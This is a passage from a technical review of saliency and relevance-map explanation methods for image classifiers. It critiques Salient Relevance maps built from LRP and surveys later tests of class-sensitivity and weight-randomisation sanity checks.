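1. They run the photo through a trained network, keep the output for the top class and set all the others to zero.
2. They use LRP to propagate that output back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of the same size as the photo.
3. They give the heatmap to the context-aware detector, whose output is the SR map.
4. They find the edges in the original photo with the Canny method, which draws thin lines where brightness changes sharply, and overlay the SR map in red.

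For the third step, Li and colleagues used the Matlab code that Goferman and colleagues had released. On the download page, Goferman and colleagues describe the code as following their 2010 and 2012 papers "with some small modifications". Li and colleagues mention only one of the detector's numerical settings, the threshold of 0.8, so they probably used the code's defaults for the others.

The paper's pseudocode differs from the original 2010 method in small ways that could mislead someone reimplementing it. It lists the scales as r, r/2 and r/4, but the 2010 method uses these for the copies it searches for matches, not for the four scales it averages at the end. The pseudocode also has the last step reweight the pixels "above 0.8", which are the attended pixels. Taken literally, this would change nothing, because an attended pixel is at distance zero from itself. The paper's text correctly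 describes the step as reweighting the pixels outside the attended areas.

Li and colleagues write that the detector obeys all four psychological principles, but their algorithm implements at most three. It has no counterpart to the face detector, which would be of little use on a heatmap.

In their 2020 survey, Das and Rad class the SR map as a gradient-based method because it uses LRP. That label fits only the first half of the procedure, since the detector involves no backward pass. Their pseudocode also gives the detector both the original photo and the heatmap, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm gives it only the heatmap and uses the photo again only for the edge overlay.

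The overlay helps a viewer see where the red areas lie. But the sharp outlines in the finished picture come from the photo and would look the same for any network. When a blurry red patch falls inside the outline of a piano, a viewer can easily think the map itself shows the piano's shape.

### Probabilities, scores and the choice of rule

Bach and colleagues started LRP from the class score before the softmax. Li and colleagues say in the text that they propagate the class probability, but they call the starting value a prediction score in their pseudocode.

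Starting LRP from a probability instead of a score may matter less than it seems. Once the forward pass has fixed every neuron's output, LRP divides any starting value in the same proportions. In the small two-input network from the earlier sections, LRP-0 turned a score of 5 into relevances of 0 and 5. A probability of 0.9 at the same output neuron would give relevances of 0 and 0.9. The pattern is the same, so the two pictures would be identical after rescaling for display. The patterns would differ only if LRP also passed through the softmax.

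Li and colleagues chose to keep only the top class, although LRP can be applied to any class. Bach and colleagues had also explained the scores of wrong classes. The detector would also allow a user to make an SR map for the second-ranked class.

The propagation rule probably matters more. Li and colleagues print only one rule, LRP-ε, and do not give a value for ε. With a small ε, this rule gives nearly the same speckled map as gradient × input on networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. If they used it in every layer, their choice of rule caused some of the scatter they complained about. LRP-z+ and the zB rule, which Montavon and colleagues had published in 2015, might have reduced the scatter without a detector. But Li and colleagues refer to an online tutorial for their implementation, so the code may use other rules in some layers.

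### Forty to two hundred seconds per image

The LRP step takes about as long as one step of backpropagation, but the detector took 40 to 200 seconds per image, depending on how complex the image was. At that speed, 500 images would take 6 to 28 hours on one machine, and the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet contest would take 23 to 116 days.

Most of this time presumably goes into comparing patches. A 250 × 250 pixel image holds nearly 5,000 half-overlapping patches, which form about 12 million pairs at full scale alone, and each comparison involves 147 pairs of numbers. In *What Makes a Patch Distinct?*, Margolin, Tal and Zelnik-Manor (2013) timed this kind of search on smaller images, at most 150 pixels long. An exact search took about 40 seconds per image, while an approximate one took 1.6 seconds and was about as accurate at finding salient objects. The slowness is therefore not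 a fundamental obstacle, but it rules out the original code for inspecting a network on thousands of photos.

### How the heatmap's colours affect the result

The detector measures differences in colour, but LRP produces a single signed number for each pixel, so the numbers have to be turned into colours first. The image file names in the source text of the paper by Li and colleagues suggest that they saved each heatmap as a JPEG and gave that to the detector. They do not name the colour scheme.

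The color scheme can change the result. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide to drawing heatmaps with an LRP software package, describes two kinds. A signed scheme might show negative relevance in blue, zero in white and positive relevance in red. An unsigned scheme runs from white to red and is meant for values where zero has no special meaning. If relevances range from −0.5 to 1 and the program maps this range onto the unsigned scheme, a pixel with zero relevance appears a third of the way from white to red.

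The table shows how far the strongest positive and negative relevances lie from zero relevance in L\*a\*b\*, where black and white are 100 apart.

| Colour scheme | Positive to zero | Negative to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Blue–white–red | 115 | 150 |
| White–red, with negative values set to zero | 115 | 0 |
| Black–grey–white | 47 | 53 |

With the blue–white–red scheme, strong evidence against the class stands out about 30% more than equally strong evidence for it, only because pure blue is farther from white than pure red is. With the white–red scheme in the second row, the evidence against the class disappears. The choice of color scheme alone could therefore produce different SR maps from the same LRP result.

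An SR map could avoid this problem simply by comparing the relevance values directly, which would treat positive and negative relevance of equal size alike. *Gaze2Segment* (2016), a method that uses eye-tracking to help outline structures in medical scans, takes a similar approach. It applies the same patch formula to grey CT images and replaces the colour distance with a difference in intensity.

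### What the detector removes and what it adds

The detector does not use the network, so two networks that produce the same heatmap get the same SR map, even if they would react differently to a change in the photo. Any information about the network in an SR map was already in the heatmap, and the detector can only select and rearrange it.

The second step could still be useful. If the scatter is noise, removing it could leave a map that agrees better with what the network relied on. But if the scattered pixels mattered to the network, the step removes correct information even as it makes the map look better. A perturbation test comparing the SR map with the LRP map of the same photo could distinguish these cases.

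The SR map also lacks two formal properties of LRP. Its values are never negative, because they come from distances, so evidence for and against the class can look the same. Its values also do not add up to the score. If every relevance in a heatmap doubles and the software rescales the colours to fit, the picture stays the same, and therefore so does the SR map. A value of 0.6 in an SR map means that the heatmap around that pixel looks unusual compared with the rest of it, not that the pixel contributed a 0.6 share of the score.

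The rest of this section describes effects that follow from the formulas as published in 2010. Li and colleagues do not report these effects, and the modified code may weaken some of them.

The formulas suppress isolated pixels, as intended. Suppose the heatmap is blank except for some bright pixels of the same colour near the centre. If n of the 49 pixels in a patch are bright, its colour distance from a blank patch is √n/7 of the largest possible distance. The most similar patches are blank ones in the corners, and their position divides this colour distance by about 3.

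| Bright pixels in the patch | Colour distance from blank | Saliency | After dividing by the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

A lone bright pixel therefore gets about a sixth of the saliency of a solid cluster with the same relevance per pixel. The smaller copies of the image increase this difference. At 30% scale, each pixel is the average of about eleven original pixels, so a lone bright pixel almost disappears while a large cluster remains.

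Dense speckle is harder to remove. Two patches of random black and white dots typically differ in about half their pixels, which gives a colour distance of 0.7, so at full scale a speckled background can be more salient than a small cluster on a blank background. Only the smaller copies, where the dots blend into an even grey, lower the speckle's saliency. A noisy LRP map may need this filtering more than a clean one, but the detector can also make more errors on it.

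The detector also favours relevance near the middle of the image. For a patch in a corner, the farthest patches are about 4/3 away in position, so the formula divides the colour distance by 5 instead of 3. A solid cluster in a corner has a saliency of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for an identical one at the centre. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so this bias makes SR maps look more sensible whether or not the network used the subject.

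The detector marks context differently in a photo and in a heatmap. In a photo, it can mark the flowers around a person because they have a visible texture. In a heatmap, it can mark the area around an object only if that area has relevance of its own or lies right beside the object. A 7 × 7 patch reaches three pixels from its centre, which at 30% scale corresponds to ten pixels in the 250-pixel image. Beyond that distance, a region with no relevance is uniform and stays dark, even if it is informative in the photo. The blur around a relevant spot can also spread a few pixels into background that the network ignored. Neither effect shows whether the network used an object's context.

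### Bright outlines and dark interiors

A more serious problem arises when relevance is spread evenly over an object. At full scale, a uniform square of about 32 × 32 pixels contains 64 identical patches, so each patch inside a larger square has 64 perfect matches and a saliency of zero. At 30% scale, the square has to be about 105 pixels wide for this to happen. The interior of an evenly relevant area somewhat larger than that, but still less than a fifth of a 250 × 250 image, would therefore be completely dark at all four scales. The last step can't restore it because it multiplies the existing saliency, which is zero.

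The border of the square stays visible because a patch that crosses it has fewer close matches. The SR map would show an outline, and a viewer might conclude that the network had relied on the object's edges when it had relied equally on the whole surface.

Margolin and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the detector, documented this tendency in photographs. They wrote that the detector looks for unique patches and so finds mostly the outline of an object. In their examples, it marked the edges of a statue, a flower and a cat but missed the uniform areas inside. They were proposing a competing method, which combines the rarity of patterns with that of colours, but their criticism is consistent with the detector's formula. When they ranked five leading detectors on five collections of photos, the context-aware one came fourth overall. Li and colleagues reasonably called it one of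 the best, since an earlier benchmark had placed it in the top four, but better detectors existed by the time they used it.

Margolin and colleagues tested photographs, not heatmaps, so the size of the effect in SR maps is uncertain. LRP-ε produces relevance maps so uneven that few areas are uniform, which should reduce the effect inside objects. Smoother rules such as LRP-z+ would reduce it less. Improving the first step of the method could therefore worsen the second step's bias toward outlines.

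## 2017 to 2019: what the Salient Relevance experiments show

Li and colleagues evaluated SR maps by comparing a few pictures by eye, making one numerical comparison with LRP and presenting three case studies. They used pretrained networks, mainly AlexNet and VGG-16, and validation photos from the ImageNet contest. They did not test the maps by altering the areas of a photo that a map highlights and measuring the change in the network's score.

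### A piano, a horse and Deep SHAP

In the SR map of the grand piano, all the brightest pixels lie on the piano, whereas in the LRP map some lie elsewhere. Li and colleagues considered it obvious that the SR map better revealed what the network had recognised. The SR map is easier to read, but a program that outlined the piano without using the network would have brought the same improvement.

The second example is a photo of a horse and a man, with a horse trailer further back. Li and colleagues ran the detector directly on the photo, and it marked all three. They took this map to represent what a person would notice. AlexNet classified the photo as "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse. The SR map marked the horse and the man's hair, but not the rest of the man or the trailer. Li and colleagues suggested that the hair resembled the horse's coat in colour and texture.

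The hair is the most informative part of this example because nobody asked to outline the horse would include it. Its inclusion in the map suggests that the map reflects something in the network and not just the viewer's idea of the object. Recolouring the hair and checking whether the score for "sorrel" fell would have tested the explanation.

In the preprint, Li and colleagues concluded from these two photos that networks treat images much as human vision does. The horse photo seems to be evidence against this, since the SR map left out most of what supposedly attracts a person's attention.

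"Beyond Saliency" also compares SR maps with Deep SHAP on four images. Deep SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each pixel by comparing the image with reference images and, like LRP, produces maps of separate pixels. This comparison was also visual, so a viewer who prefers regions to separate pixels will prefer the SR map regardless of what the network relied on. Running the saliency detector on the Deep SHAP maps as well would have shown whether the difference came from LRP or from the detector.

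### Similarity to a map of the original photo

The one quantitative test used AlexNet and 500 ImageNet images. For each image, Li and colleagues ran the detector on the original photo and used the result as a reference. They then measured how closely the LRP map and the SR map resembled it, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are. For a small window x of one image and the same window y of the other, it is

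SSIM(x, y) = (2·μ_x·μ_y + C1) · (2·σ_xy + C2) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C1) · (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)]

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in each window, σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows, and C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The overall score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and unrelated patterns score close to 0.

Suppose one window has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the other has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Without the constants, the brightness part is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 and the pattern part is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the SSIM is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

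On average, the SR maps scored 1.70 times as high as the LRP maps. In the two examples that Li and colleagues printed, the score rose from 0.276 to 0.504 and from 0.049 to 0.083, or by factors of about 1.8 and 1.7. Although these ratios are similar, the first SR map moderately resembles its reference, while the second has almost no resemblance to its own.

The main weakness of this test is that the same detector produced both the SR map and the reference. The detector suppresses isolated pixels, darkens uniform areas and favours the middle of the picture, whether its input is a photo or a heatmap. Its outputs therefore tend to resemble each other in ways that a raw LRP map cannot match.

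Smoothing alone can raise the score a great deal. Suppose that in one window the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the LRP map contains the same pattern plus unrelated pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the pattern varies slowly, averaging neighbouring pixels weakens the noise and barely changes the pattern. With equal average brightness and no constants, the results are as follows.

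| Processing of the noisy map | Remaining noise | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Average over 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Average over 4 × 4 pixels | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Averaging four pixels doubles the score, which is more than the reported gain, without adding any information about the network. The numbers are invented, so they show only that a gain of this size is easy to get.

SSIM also gives high scores to black areas of a map where the reference is black. With the usual constants (C1 = 0.0001 and C2 = 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1), a window where both maps are black scores 1. If the reference is black but the LRP map has faint speckle, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the window scores about 0.003. A detector that removes the speckle raises that score from almost 0 to 1, whether the speckle was noise or evidence. Likewise, an entirely black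 map would score well on any photo with a large plain background.

### A standard that conflicts with the examples

Even without the shared processing, a high score would indicate plausibility, because the test measures how closely a map of the network resembles a stand-in for human attention. Li and colleagues use the detector's map of the photo as that stand-in, although they did not record where anyone looked.

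Elsewhere, the paper treats a difference from the same reference as a discovery. It praises the SR map of the horse photo for leaving out the man and the trailer, which the reference included. An SR map that marked all three would have matched the reference better but would have been wrong by the paper's own account of the photo. The paper has no consistent rule for telling a good SR map from a bad one, because it counts agreement with human attention as success in the numerical test but disagreement as insight in the examples.

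The paper contains no comparison with gradient saliency either. In the perturbation tests by Samek and colleagues, LRP maps were more faithful than gradient maps, and in the SSIM test, SR maps scored higher than LRP maps. Together, these results don't show that SR maps beat gradient maps on either measure. The detector may have removed some of the pixels that gave LRP its advantage in the perturbation tests, and gradient maps might resemble the photo's saliency map more than LRP maps do, perhaps even more than SR maps do.

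SR maps would be easy to test directly with the perturbation test, which requires only a ranking of the squares in a photo. An SR map provides that ranking, as LRP and gradient maps do.

### A coach that AlexNet called a cinema

In the first case study, Li and colleagues tried to explain why VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet. AlexNet's top-1 error rate on ImageNet is 42.9%, and VGG-16's is 27%. They picked photos that AlexNet misclassified and VGG-16 classified correctly, and compared the two networks' SR maps.

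Li and colleagues' main example is a photo of a red bus with a white stripe, parked in front of buildings. VGG-16 correctly classified the photo as "coach", and its SR map marked only the bus. AlexNet classified it as "cinema", and its SR map marked parts of both the bus and the buildings. Li and colleagues inferred that AlexNet had misidentified the bus as the marquee above a cinema entrance. In eight more photos, AlexNet's map again covered several things, such as a fish and a sea anemone, or a motorhome and a motorcycle. They concluded that VGG-16 outperforms AlexNet because it is better at separating objects.

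The marquee is a good guess and would explain an otherwise baffling mistake. But AlexNet's map is for "cinema" and VGG-16's is for "coach", and since a cinema is a building, relevance on the buildings is not surprising. Making a "coach" map for both networks would have helped separate the effect of the network from that of the answer. Covering the buildings and running AlexNet again would have tested the marquee idea.

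The choice of photos is also a problem, because AlexNet misclassified all nine. If its maps also cover several objects when its answer is right, the pattern doesn't explain the errors. To settle this, someone would have to count how often such maps occur among right and wrong answers, preferably without knowing which answers are right.

### A wolf that VGG-16 called an ox

The second study examines VGG-16's mistakes. In one photo, a grey wolf in the centre runs from a black ox, which is only partly visible on the left. The detector's map marked the wolf, while the SR map marked the ox. VGG-16 classified the photo as "ox", but the ImageNet label is "gray wolf". In eight other errors, the SR map also marked a single object, such as a helmet, a mailbox or a desk. Li and colleagues concluded that VGG-16 can recognise only one object in a picture and ignores the context.

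The SR map fits the answer here and helps a viewer see that the network did not mistake the wolf for an ox. The general conclusion is much weaker, because these SR maps explain only the top class, and a map of the evidence for "ox" should mark the ox. VGG-16 may have given "gray wolf" the second-highest score, and an SR map for that class might have marked the wolf.

It's also debatable whether "ox" is a failure of understanding, since the photo contains an ox. ImageNet gives each photo one label even when the photo shows several things, which is why the contest's main measure allowed five guesses.

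The two studies use the same pattern, a map with a single object, to explain opposite outcomes. They treat this as evidence that VGG-16 could separate objects properly when it was right about the coach, but that it missed the context when it was wrong about the wolf. Because the pattern accompanies both right and wrong answers, it cannot by itself explain either.

### The same photo in two networks

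The third study compares VGG-16 with VGG-Face, a network with the same 16-layer structure that was trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. The main photo shows a girl holding a puppy. VGG-16 classified the photo as "Labrador retriever", and its SR map marked the dog's face. The SR map for VGG-Face marked the girl's face. In eight more photos, each with a face and another prominent object, VGG-Face's maps again marked the face, while VGG-16's maps marked objects such as a harp, a microphone or a pair of sunglasses.

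This is the best of the case studies because the photo, network structure and detector were the same for both maps. The difference must therefore come from the networks, so an SR map doesn't merely show whatever is conspicuous in the photo.

The comparison between VGG-Face and VGG-16 shows less about what each network failed to use. Li and colleagues wrote that VGG-Face "completely ignores the dog" and that VGG-16 does not respond to the girl's face because its training data contained no human faces. The second claim is doubtful. VGG-16's training set, ImageNet, has few classes for people, but many of its photos show them, including one of the paper's own examples, a girl in a black fur coat. A network that learns "sunglasses" from such photos could well use the face around them. The maps also differ partly because VGG-16 was identifying a dog's breed and VGG-Face was identifying a person.

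### What a dark area in an SR map means

Much of this reasoning depends on areas that are dark in a map, like the trailer, the wolf or the girl's face. A dark area does not show that the network made no use of what is there, because several other things can make an area dark.

The most obvious is the detector, which is meant to remove part of the relevance. Suppose 196 equally relevant pixels form a solid 14 × 14 block, and another 196 pixels with the same relevance are spread over a 98 × 98 area, one in every 7 × 7 square. Both groups contribute equally to the score, but according to the detector's published formulas, the block would be bright and the scattered pixels would almost vanish. A network that took half its evidence from the texture of a trailer could therefore have an SR map that doesn't show the trailer.

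Li and colleagues left out the LRP map of the horse photo "for conciseness". Without it to compare with the SR map, a reader can't tell whether LRP assigned no relevance to the trailer or the detector erased it.

The heatmap is not conclusive either, since an input with zero relevance can still affect the score, as x1 did in the small two-input network. Testing whether VGG-16 used the wolf would require painting over the wolf and checking whether the score for "ox" changes.

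A bright area is more reliable evidence than a dark one, because the detector marks little where the heatmap is blank, apart from a narrow margin.

### Missing controls

The SSIM gain could come from what the network has learned, from LRP, or simply from the detector. Repeating the test with other inputs to the detector would help tell these apart.

| Input to the detector | What a similar gain would mean |
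|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | The gain does not depend on LRP |
| LRP map with its values shuffled | The gain does not depend on where the relevance lies |
| LRP map of an untrained network | The gain does not depend on anything the network has learned |

In each case, the gain is the rise in SSIM from the unprocessed map to the detector's output. Shuffling single pixels would spread the relevance evenly and destroy every cluster, so a fairer version would shuffle larger blocks to keep the map's texture. Li and colleagues ran none of these controls.

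They also did not compare the detector with ordinary blurring, a serious alternative. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and its longer successor, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), applied a Gaussian blur to gradient × input maps, which made them less noisy and better at locating the relevant part of the image.

Both works give the same reason for the improvement. A blur replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so each blurred value approximates a small region's contribution to the score, which is close to what SR maps are supposed to show. Blurring should also help LRP-ε maps of AlexNet and VGG-16, because these maps are nearly the same as gradient × input maps.

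Blurring also has formal advantages over the detector. It preserves the sum of the relevances except at the borders, so the regions still add up to the score. It keeps positive and negative values apart until they overlap, treats the corners much like the centre and is far faster. Its drawback is that nearby positive and negative relevances cancel. But unless SR maps beat blurred LRP maps in a perturbation test, there is little reason to prefer the slower method.

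### Whether relevance maps help people predict a network

Li and colleagues argued that maps are more useful if they suit human perception, but they did not test the maps on people. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary LRP maps this way in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photo.

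The network was a version of VGG-16 adapted to the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC photos. The researchers deliberately did not maximize its accuracy, so that there would be mistakes to predict. Each participant saw the same 14 photos, seven for each animal. With every photo, they saw 12 similar training images and the network's results for them: six where it had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had wrongly reported it. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, made with α = 2 and β = 1. Independently, half saw the network's class scores. Nobody saw a map of the photo whose result they had to predict. Participants received £8, plus £0.50 for each correct prediction.

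Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 photos out of 14 instead of 7.7. The class scores made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident participants were.

The maps helped a little, and the result barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photos, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this. The study compared maps with no maps but had no group that saw shuffled or otherwise meaningless maps, which might have helped just by making people look more closely at the animals.

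Participants were much better at predicting the network's correct recognitions (79.4%) than its false alarms (46.9%) or misses (36.7%). The study's conclusion instead gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These figures are probably for participants who saw the maps, since they fit that group's overall average. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came from photos the network got wrong, mostly misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warned against comparing the kinds of outcome because they had not fully balanced the order of the photos and had included none where the network correctly reported no animal.

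The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants who saw maps listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% were ones a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. The share was 54.6% among participants without maps, who more often mentioned general properties such as the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues worried that maps may distract people from properties like contrast and lighting, which can affect the network but have no particular location. They also found the maps nearly useless when the network had missed an animal, because these maps highlighted very little and could not show what evidence was lacking.

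SR maps would share these limits, and because they remove more of the heatmap, they might draw even more attention to a few parts of the object. They might also be easier to learn from. A third group with SR maps, which the study did not include, would be a simple way to find out. In the pilot tests, most participants preferred LRP maps, which trace the contours of objects, to maps from LIME, a method that highlights whole patches of an image. LIME's patches are cruder than SR regions, but the preference is a reason to doubt that people always want regions.

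### Later use of SR maps

There seem to be few published uses of SR maps and even fewer independent tests, if any, although the Stony Brook University record of the paper by Li and colleagues lists 38 citations. Das and Rad described the method in their 2020 survey but tested nothing, and their summary table leaves the columns for the networks used and for comments blank.

Other overviews mention LRP but not SR maps. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) gives LRP, SmoothGrad and three other methods as its classic examples of heatmaps. The long list of abbreviations in *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) includes two variants of LRP and a region-based method called XRAI, but not SR. These omissions are only weak evidence that SR maps have been neglected. Mohamed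 and colleagues also warn that some of the most visually appealing methods are unreliable and do little more than detect edges, so a tidy map may still be unreliable.

*Relevance-CAM* (2021) also uses LRP to highlight regions, but it builds on class activation maps. These maps add up the outputs of a convolutional layer's filters, weighting each filter by its importance for the class. Such layers have a coarse grid, so the maps show regions without further processing. *Relevance-CAM* gets the weights from LRP instead of gradients, to avoid the noise that shattered gradients cause in the middle layers. Its regions come from the network's own filters, whereas an SR map's regions come from a program that has no access to the network.

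## 2017 to 2026: do relevance maps depend on the class and on the whole network?

Li and colleagues took the SR map of the wolf photo to show why VGG-16 classified the photo as "ox". This assumes that the underlying LRP map would have looked different for "gray wolf", and also if the network had learned other weights. From 2017 onward, several teams tested such assumptions, and some versions of LRP did badly.

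### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) began with a simpler requirement in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*: a map should not depend on how an engineer happens to store the pixels. They added a constant m to every input and changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m. The two changes cancel:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The gradient and every neuron's output are the same as before, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that the map should also stay the same. They called this requirement input invariance.

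LRP-0 violates it even in the small two-input network from the earlier sections. The score is 5 in every row below because the biases make up for the shift.

| Stored input (x1, x2) | Gradient | Gradient × input and LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), original | 0, 2.5 | 0, 5 |
| (0, 1), both shifted by −1 | 0, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| (1, −2), x2 shifted by −4 | 0, 2.5 | 0, −5 |

In the last row, the input that supplied the whole score looks like strong evidence against the class. The biases receive a relevance of 10.

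Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test on handwritten digits, using a network with three 1,024-neuron layers that reached 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. The maps stayed the same for the gradient and for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU layer on the way back. Gradient × input and LRP-0 failed because their maps changed. Both methods give no relevance to pixels with a value of 0, which are the blank background in the original coding and the full-ink strokes after the shift. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help the methods that failed.

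These methods fail because they implicitly use zero as a baseline, which gives the two maps different reference points. Integrated gradients failed with a reference image of zeros but passed with a black one, because the black image shifts with the pixel values. Sarpong and Commey also attribute this kind of sensitivity to an unspecified baseline. Within LRP, the zB rule avoids the problem at the pixel layer, but LRP-ε does not. Higgs and colleagues point out that LRP-ε has the same implicit zero baseline as gradient × input.

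A black reference is not always enough. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the pixels by a pattern instead of a single number, choosing

m = ŝ / gradient − x

so that gradient × input would produce any picture ŝ they liked. They chose a hand-drawn cat. Even after they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, to keep the digit visible, a cat appeared in the maps for gradient × input, LRP-0 and integrated gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution, which learns its reference from how the training data vary, was unaffected because adding a constant doesn't change the variation.

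The cat is less alarming than it looks, because producing it requires control over both the preprocessing and the biases, and a reference that included the same pattern would remove it. The zB rule would also resist it if the software stored a separate lowest and highest value for each pixel. But the objection does establish that readers cannot interpret an LRP-0 or LRP-ε map without knowing which colour the software stores as zero.

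### Nearly the same map for every class

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) showed that LRP can produce nearly the same map for different classes, a problem that a well-chosen reference does not solve. Gu, Yang and Tresp applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using zB for the first layer and LRP-z+ for the others. For each photo, they made one map for each of the three top classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. All four maps were almost identical. In photos with both a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

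These maps were not class-discriminative, meaning they did not change as they should when a different class was explained. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the forward pass, which determines which ReLU neurons are active and which inputs the max-pooling units select. Relevance can flow only through those, whatever the class. But LRP-0 is limited to the same neurons, and its maps do differ between classes, as Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 figures confirm. This limit therefore can't be the whole explanation.

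Their remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), makes a second map for everything other than the target class and subtracts it:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

The dual map starts with the same score as the target's map, z_t, but spreads it equally over the other N − 1 classes. Because LRP is linear in its starting values once the forward pass is fixed, subtracting the dual map from the target's map is the same as running one backward pass that starts with z_t at the target and −z_t/(N − 1) at every other class. The subtraction cancels relevance common to all classes. A second version, CLRP2, gets the dual map by reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer, which also works for neurons inside the network. In a photo of a toyshop, the LRP maps for eight VGG-16 neurons were almost the same, while the CLRP2 maps marked different toy animals, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering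 the patch marked for one neuron usually reduced that neuron's output the most.

On the zebra and elephant photos, both versions of CLRP marked only the animal whose class was being explained. The numerical evidence is weaker. Gu and colleagues found the brightest pixel in each map for the correct class, replaced the 9 × 9 patch around it in the photo with average colours, and measured how much the output for that class fell across 50,000 ImageNet photos.

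| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

CLRP clearly beat LRP on AlexNet but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation easily beat both. Gu and colleagues classify guided backpropagation as not class-discriminative. Most ImageNet photos have one main object, so a method can do well in this comparison by finding that object without distinguishing between classes.

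### Subtracting according to probability

CLRP penalises all the other classes equally, however implausible they are. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) replaced this with a penalty that depends on the network's own probabilities in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method, SGLRP, starts the backward pass from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each class score:

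- Target class: p_t · (1 − p_t)
- Any other class n: −p_t · p_n

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and the other 998 classes 0.1 in total. The zebra output starts with a relevance of 0.24, the elephant output with −0.18, and the rest share −0.06. The elephant output therefore receives three quarters of the negative relevance. In CLRP it would receive 1/999, the same share as every other class except "zebra".

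The starting values add up to zero in both methods, so the pixel values do too, until the final step removes the negative ones. A contrastive map therefore shows what favours the zebra over its competitors, instead of dividing the zebra's score among the pixels. What favours the zebra over its competitors may be only a small part of what made its score high.

Iwana and colleagues tested VGG-16 on 50,000 photos, covering each photo at the brightest spot of its relevance map with a patch one to nine pixels across. SGLRP lowered the probability of the correct class more than LRP or CLRP did at every patch size, though Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more than SGLRP with patches of five pixels or more. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarse map that weights the filters of the last convolutional layer by their gradients.

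They then did the same for the class with the second-highest probability, which is a better test because the relevant object is often not the most prominent one. SGLRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Covering the brightest spot of the LRP map made the second class more probable, which suggests that the spot lay on the first class's object. The softmax exaggerates this effect because the class probabilities must sum to 1. The test also suits SGLRP, the only method of the three that starts from a probability. Results for the scores before the softmax would also be useful.

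SGLRP did poorly when the target object filled the whole picture or was a minor part of it, like the chocolate sauce in one photo. When the target was minor, the penalties for other classes outweighed the evidence for it.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map changes when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photos, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained small networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

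Gradient maps changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed as the weights became random, although Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later reported in *When Explanations Lie* that a software bug had exaggerated this stability for the early layers. Gradient × input fell in between. In its maps of a junco photo, the bird was still recognisable after much of the network had become random. The rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero because the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once, but it stayed well above zero when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs.

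The bird remains visible in the map because it is in the photo. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the result still mostly showed the structure of the image. They did not test LRP directly, but they noted that LRP-ε approximates gradient × input, so the same warning applies to it. An object visible in such a map may come from the photo rather than from anything the network computed.

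### Why LRP-z+ maps converge

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP and found a mathematical reason for the failures. In LRP-z+, each neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares. The shares between two layers form a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices.

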